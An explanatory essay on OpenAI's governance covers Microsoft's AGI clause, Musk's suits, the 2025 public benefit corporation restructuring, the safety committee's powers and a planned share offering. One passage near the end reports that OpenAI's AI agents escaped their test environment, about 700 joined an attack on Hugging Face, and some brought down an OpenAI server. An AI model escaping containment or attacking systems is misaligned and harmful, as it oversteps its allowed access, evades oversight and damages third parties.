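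The people with a reason to complain also had few rights. If the board had kept quiet about an AGI in 2023, Microsoft would have kept its license and had no reason to object. OpenAI wouldn't have sued over its own board's decision. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have argued that the directors were neglecting the charity's mission by letting Microsoft have technology the charity had reserved. But they would have needed to show that no honest and careful board could have doubted that the model was AGI, and the definition was so loose that there would almost always have been room for doubt.

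Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft might have wanted OpenAI to declare AGI, because that would have lifted the limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI from OpenAI's technology. If Microsoft came close to those limits, it could have accused OpenAI of withholding the declaration to hold back a competitor. The panel could only verify a declaration OpenAI had made, so Microsoft would have had to persuade a judge that OpenAI had an unwritten duty to make one. Judges are reluctant to add duties to a contract that two large companies negotiated in detail.

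### Musk's request for a ruling on GPT-4

Musk (2024) tried to get around the board by asking the Superior Court in San Francisco to rule that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's license. His *Complaint* of February 29 sought the same ruling on Q*, a secretive OpenAI project known mainly from press reports, and on other models in development.

Musk's evidence consisted largely of exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, in the 99th percentile on a verbal test for graduate school applicants, and 77% on an exam for advanced sommeliers. He also quoted Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

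This was weak evidence that GPT-4 met the definition in the license. Passing the bar exam isn't the same as practicing law, and Musk claimed only that GPT-4 was superior to humans on a "wide variety" of economically valuable tasks, which could be far fewer than most. The quotation from Microsoft's researchers was awkward for the company, but they had called the system incomplete and weren't applying the contract.

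Musk's own allegation that the license left the decision to OpenAI's board was a deeper problem for the request, because if the board did have that authority, a judge couldn't simply substitute another answer. To explain why the board's silence shouldn't count, Musk argued that the directors who took over after Altman's return in November 2023 were "captured, conflicted, and compliant." He wrote that they would always have a reason to delay, so AGI, like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, would always be a day away.

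Musk was also the wrong person to enforce the license because he wasn't a party to it. He didn't name Microsoft as a defendant, so a ruling wouldn't normally have bound the company whose rights he wanted to end. None of his five claims was for breach of the license. His contract claim concerned a "Founding Agreement" to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and its technology open. He said the founders had recorded this agreement in emails and in the charity's certificate of incorporation.

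Musk's claim that OpenAI had broken a promise to him was his best route to a ruling on AGI. If OpenAI had promised him that it would develop AGI for humanity rather than for a company's profit, a court might have had to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI to determine whether OpenAI had broken that promise. That finding would have been about Musk's agreement with OpenAI, assuming one existed, and Microsoft could still have relied on its license.

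OpenAI called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent" in its March 2024 reply (Fortune, 2024). The court never ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. Musk dropped the case on June 11 without prejudice, meaning he could file it again (Bloomberg Law, *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, 2024). A hearing had been scheduled for the next day (ABC News, *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation*).

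Musk's later federal case, which he lost in 2026 because he had sued too late, didn't settle the question either. He named Microsoft this time, but the judge rejected his claim that it had unjustly enriched itself at his expense. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that the claim required at least a "quasi-contractual" relationship between him and Microsoft. At trial the judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case," according to The Information, and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail.

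### The board, a panel or a judge

Musk's concern about the board's conflict of interest was reasonable. In 2023 OpenAI relied on Microsoft's computers, and Musk alleged that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of the $10 billion it had promised. Microsoft had also gained a nonvoting observer's seat on the board. These ties to Microsoft might well make directors hesitate to declare AGI.

He also argued that the new directors knew less about AI than those they replaced and that Altman had chosen them. The lack of expertise matters less than he suggested, since a board can hire people to test a model. Altman's influence is the more serious concern. Altman testified in 2026, AP reported, that OpenAI's founders didn't think AGI "could be under the control of any one person." If he had picked the directors, he could have strongly influenced whether they declared AGI.

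The board also had a motive to declare AGI too early, because OpenAI would gain commercially. Siegler, in *OpenAI Gets Their Cake and Microsoft Gets Their Stake*, calls the board's role "a huge conflict of interest." The strength of these opposing pressures would depend on how much OpenAI needed Microsoft at the time, so they don't cancel out. The conflict wouldn't invalidate the clause, because Microsoft knew in 2019 that the board was OpenAI's, and courts generally hold experienced companies to such bargains. It would matter mainly as evidence if Microsoft accused the board of bad faith.

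An expert panel chosen in advance has advantages over a court. The companies can pick its members before either knows which answer it will want. Experts can examine a model's confidential details in private and may decide within weeks, whereas the catastrophe bond dispute lasted five years. A jury would have to learn the subject from witnesses paid by the two companies.

Experts are better at measuring a model than at interpreting a contract. They could determine how often it outperforms accountants, but they couldn't tell from their technical knowledge whether the companies meant "most" to be measured by wages or by number of workers. When a contract appoints someone as an expert, Delaware judges usually read the appointment as covering specific factual questions and decide the legal ones themselves, unless the contract gives the expert broader powers. An arbitrator can normally decide both.

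The panel would have worked best if the companies had agreed on how to measure AGI and left the experts to apply that measure. Siegler doubted that a panel could define AGI when the companies couldn't. The companies never published the definition in their contract, so outsiders cannot tell how much was left for the experts to decide.

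## What the 2025 restructuring kept and what it dropped

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI's investors exchanged their interests in a limited liability company for stock in a corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The operating agreement, which contained the boxed notice, stopped governing their investment. That agreement's Charter priority had covered every decision the company made. The new corporation's certificate of incorporation has a narrower rule, under which directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues but must weigh it against other interests, including stockholders' financial interests, on everything else.

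### What Delaware asks of a PBC's directors

Under section 362 of Delaware's corporation law, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI Group's public benefit is the nonprofit's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

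The law does not say how much weight directors must give to profit. Fried and Reiter (2026), two legal scholars at Harvard, point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that directors could give it a third of the weight or only a fifth, and that no Delaware court has offered guidance.

Section 365 makes the directors' balancing decisions hard to challenge. A decision satisfies their duties if they were informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Suppose the board spent $2 billion on free ChatGPT accounts for schools in poor countries. A stockholder who thought this was wasteful, or who thought the mission required $20 billion, would have to show that no sensible person could agree with the board. Even a stockholder who won would get no damages from directors who had no conflict of interest, because a clause in OpenAI's certificate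 protects them.

Managers who put profit ahead of the mission broke a term of the old agreement, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation may put profit first if they have honestly weighed the competing interests.

Not For Private Gain (2025), in its May letter to the attorneys general, argued that firing such directors wouldn't help, because their replacements would owe the same duty to balance and might feel bound to make the same choice. This is a little overstated. Section 365 accepts almost any sensible balance, so new directors could lawfully favor the mission, though the statute wouldn't require them to.

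### Who may sue over the balance

Under Section 367, only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of stock. For a company listed on a national exchange, $2 million of stock is enough, so going public would let many more of OpenAI's investors sue.

Stockholders might not sue to defend the mission. According to Not For Private Gain, as of May 2025 no reported case involved stockholders enforcing a PBC's public benefit, more than a decade after Delaware passed its PBC law. Stockholders who sued for that purpose would be paying legal fees to make the company give less weight to their own returns.

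The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, is an exception. It has no duty to maximize its returns, and its 26% stake at the restructuring was far above the threshold for suing. But it can replace the PBC's directors without going to court, and nearly all of its own directors also sit on the PBC's board, which it would be suing.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the restructuring, and they used that power to restore some of the old priority. California's terms are in a signed memorandum that neither side can end alone, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware issued a parallel statement that it would not object, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes the commitments behind it.

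The most important concession is in Article III of the PBC's certificate. On safety and security issues, the directors "must solely consider the Mission" and not stockholders' financial interests. The article also protects them from any liability for complying.

Within its limits, the new rule is stronger than the boxed notice. The notice ranked the mission above profit but still allowed managers to consider profit. It was also on the cover of a private agreement and referred readers to a section the public has never seen. The new rule is an operative term in a public filing, and it expressly covers fiduciary duties, which the notice didn't mention.

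The rule depends heavily on the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, "safety and security issues" include everything the committee's members do in that role. The committee has an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions, and the nonprofit and the PBC agreed to put that right in a contract. The committee can also halt the release of a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but can't be one of its directors.

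Suppose OpenAI finishes a model that scores just below the company's limit for help with biological weapons, while a rival is about to launch a competing product. The committee could demand more safeguards or stop the release, and the PBC's directors couldn't count the lost sales against that decision. If a stockholder sued the directors over the lost revenue, the certificate's protection from liability would apply. In deciding whether to put advertisements in the model's answers, the directors would normally balance revenue against other interests.

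In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (November 2025), Not For Private Gain regrets that the mission-only rule doesn't expressly cover lobbying. OpenAI might therefore consider its stockholders' interests when deciding whether to oppose a safety law. Fried and Reiter expect the rule to apply widely because so many AI projects raise safety questions. Either could be right, because the committee's exact powers depend on a September 2024 board resolution and a contract, neither of which is public.

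### Control through Class N stock

The Foundation appoints the PBC's directors through Class N shares, which only it holds. Holding one Class N share gives it a majority of the votes for directors, however many ordinary shares others own. Its 26% stake is its share of the company's value and does not measure its power over the board, though Fortune (2026) reported that by keeping that stake the nonprofit had "ceded 74% control."

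The Foundation can also remove directors at any time. Other stockholders can do so by a two-thirds vote, but can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Fried and Reiter read the certificate as excluding the Foundation's own shares from that vote, while Not For Private Gain assumes they count. Given the stakes held in October 2025, the other investors would have needed Microsoft's 27% under either reading if the Foundation opposed them. With Microsoft's support, they could have removed about three of ten directors, and the Foundation would have chosen the replacements.

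The memorandum also gives the Foundation a veto over changing the PBC's mission, selling material assets and issuing new shares that carry votes for directors. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission. The notice gives the state enough time to seek a court order, but the state has no veto of its own.

The memorandum lets the Foundation's board choose to give up its Class N stock, which is the arrangement's weak point. The main obstacle to doing so would be the directors' legal duty to the charity.

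### The old terms, one by one

The table compares the old investor terms with the passages of Article III that Fried and Reiter quote and with the full California memorandum.

| Old term | PBC's certificate | California memorandum | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission and Charter come before profit | The mission alone, on safety and security | Requires that rule, and publication of the Charter | Part of the priority |
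| Freedom to reinvest all cash | Not in the quoted passages | No | The board's ordinary power over dividends |
| No obligation to make a profit | Only on safety and security | Only on safety and security | Elsewhere, a duty to weigh stockholders' interests |
| View the investment as a donation | Not in the quoted passages | No | Apparently nothing |
| Nonprofit's directors owe duties only to the nonprofit | Not when they act as PBC directors | Duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public | Two sets of duties, mostly held by the same people |

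The boxed notice placed the Charter's principles alongside the mission, ahead of profit, but Article III's safety rule refers only to the mission. California required the PBC to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes a commitment to use those principles. An attorney in Delaware's office called the Charter one of the key concessions the state won. But Not For Private Gain notes that the Charter's pledge to stop competing with a careful rival and help it would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate, which it isn't.

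OpenAI could still keep that pledge. If its directors treated helping the rival as a safety matter, they would have to ignore the stockholders' losses. If a judge considered it an ordinary business decision, the directors would probably still win, because a sensible person could approve of it. Forcing reluctant directors to help would be much harder. An attorney general would have to argue that the Foundation was failing its mission by leaving them in place. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI," which would support that argument.

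The wording of the mission has also changed. The notice referred to ensuring that "safe" AGI "is developed and benefits all of humanity." The certificate's main clause leaves out "safe," and a later sentence says only that the company "may" support safe development. Fortune quotes a critic, Ebrahim, who took a similar omission from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings as a sign that profits now ranked above safety. The omission is weak evidence for that, because the certificate also forbids directors to consider profit in safety decisions.

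OpenAI hardly needs the old permission to reinvest. In a Delaware corporation, the board decides whether to pay dividends, and stockholders can rarely force it to. In a famous exception from Michigan, the state's supreme court ordered Ford Motor in 1919 to pay its stockholders about $19 million after Henry Ford made clear he cared more about cheap cars than about their dividends. Directors of a public benefit corporation are better protected from such a ruling than Ford was because they may lawfully pursue a public benefit.

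Reinvestment is also less of a disadvantage to investors than it was. Under the old caps, spending money on research could delay a payout but could not raise its maximum. Now that the caps are gone, successful research can make every share more valuable.

Before the restructuring, OpenAI told investors that it was under no obligation to make a profit. The directors of a public benefit corporation can't take that position, except on safety and security, because they have to consider the stockholders' financial interests. In practice, this gives investors a right to some consideration, but the directors don't have to maximize profit. A board that considered those interests and then chose a less profitable plan would be hard to challenge.

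The notice's warning that the company "may never make a profit" could still come true, since no change of corporate form could have prevented that.

The advice to view an investment in the spirit of a donation suited a capped interest in a company that had promised to put its mission first, but it suits ordinary stock much less well. The memorandum contains no equivalent advice and does not address the role of money after AGI. Because the advice never changed anyone's rights, dropping it removed a frank description of what the company was selling but no investor protection.

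Under the 2018 term sheet, the directors owed their duties "exclusively to the Nonprofit." Before 2025, they could oversee the business as directors of the nonprofit alone. The Foundation's directors still owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public, but most of them are now also directors of the PBC, where they owe duties to the corporation and its stockholders.

California requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training. According to the Attorney General's memorandum, the training should ensure that their duties are "to the mission, not to private or other interests." That fairly describes a Foundation director's position, but it is odd to teach it to a PBC director, who by law must consider the stockholders' interests in most decisions.

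### Does the nonprofit really control the company?

Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. One of them, Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory", citing a lack of evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board's removal of Altman in 2023 is arguably such evidence, though he was back within a week.

Better evidence came out at the Musk trial in May 2026, where Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model, and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. He said the company hadn't pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a September review of how OpenAI had kept its commitments, called this encouraging but noted that nobody outside the company knows when or why the committee acted.

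The review's greater concern is an incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their test environment, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required." On July 4, the agents brought down one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its cyber tests three days later. The review marks OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule.

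The cautious label is appropriate because the incident suggests that people at OpenAI made poor safety decisions, but not that any director weighed profit in making them. The directors may not have known, since it isn't public whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warning signs. A rule about what directors may consider has little effect on decisions that never reach them.

This makes the committee's resources important. Its members are part-time, and the review found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the PBC, although the Foundation had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." He was answering a question about research staff and may have meant something narrower, but his description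 omits the committee's power to stop a release.

The critics' other main complaint is that the boards overlap, since a director who has just approved a product for the PBC is unlikely to veto it for the Foundation. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who serves only on the Foundation's board. In early November 2026, just after that deadline, OpenAI's structure page still described this as a future step, although the company had updated the page to add a new director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. OpenAI may have met the requirement without saying so there. It also had to publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission, but had not done so by the time of the September review.

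OpenAI says that sharing directors helps the mission and the business advance together and avoids "fragmented governance," and it calls its arrangement the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. MLex's *OpenAI announces public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC* (2025) reproduces the company's announcement, in which OpenAI said that the changes it made after talking to the attorneys general had left both the company and the public better off. Shared directors do know the business well, which might have helped the board that learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. But the second board's vote adds nothing if the shared directors always vote the same way on both boards.

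Fried and Reiter worry instead that the nonprofit's directors could do too much. They compare OpenAI to Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2021 the board announced that the company would stop selling ice cream through its Israeli licensee. The dispute that followed hurt Unilever's investors and was still partly in court in 2026. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the board wanted. Fried and Reiter see Altman's firing as a similar failure, since he returned and several safety-minded researchers later left.

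Fried and Reiter conclude that, apart from the end of the caps, the 2025 structure is much like the old one, whereas Not For Private Gain calls the loss of direct management control a "significant downgrade." Both descriptions are accurate. Fried and Reiter focus on what the directors may do to investors, which has hardly changed because directors can still sacrifice profit for the mission. The critics are concerned with the directors' duty to the public, which once covered the whole business and now covers only safety and security.

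Within that smaller area, the attorneys general may be better placed than before. Under the old structure, they could rely only on the nonprofit's duties as a charity. California now has its own signed agreement with specific promises, as well as a right to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders.

### The share offering

Ordinary investors may soon have to weigh these terms. On June 8, 2026, CBS News reported that OpenAI had submitted a confidential S-1, the registration statement a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. OpenAI hadn't set a date for the offering and said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company."

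OpenAI has since postponed the offering. In September, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quoted Altman as calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public." The latest target is the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

OpenAI had not published a prospectus by early December 2026, so the purple box had no successor yet. A company that files confidentially must publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it starts promoting the shares to investors. OpenAI's will need a section on risks, which will very likely warn that directors can put the mission ahead of profit and that public stockholders can't choose the board.

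In a public offering, OpenAI would have good reason to disclose its risks thoroughly. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration statement without proving that the company knew it was false. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects some predictions by companies, but not those made in initial public offerings. A warning to view the investment in the spirit of a donation would be legal, but the banks selling the shares would probably want it removed.

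Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the offering. The documents attached to the filing could reveal more than the warnings. Companies generally have to attach their certificate of incorporation and their most important contracts. If OpenAI treats the safety committee's contract as one of those contracts, outsiders will finally be able to read what the committee can block.
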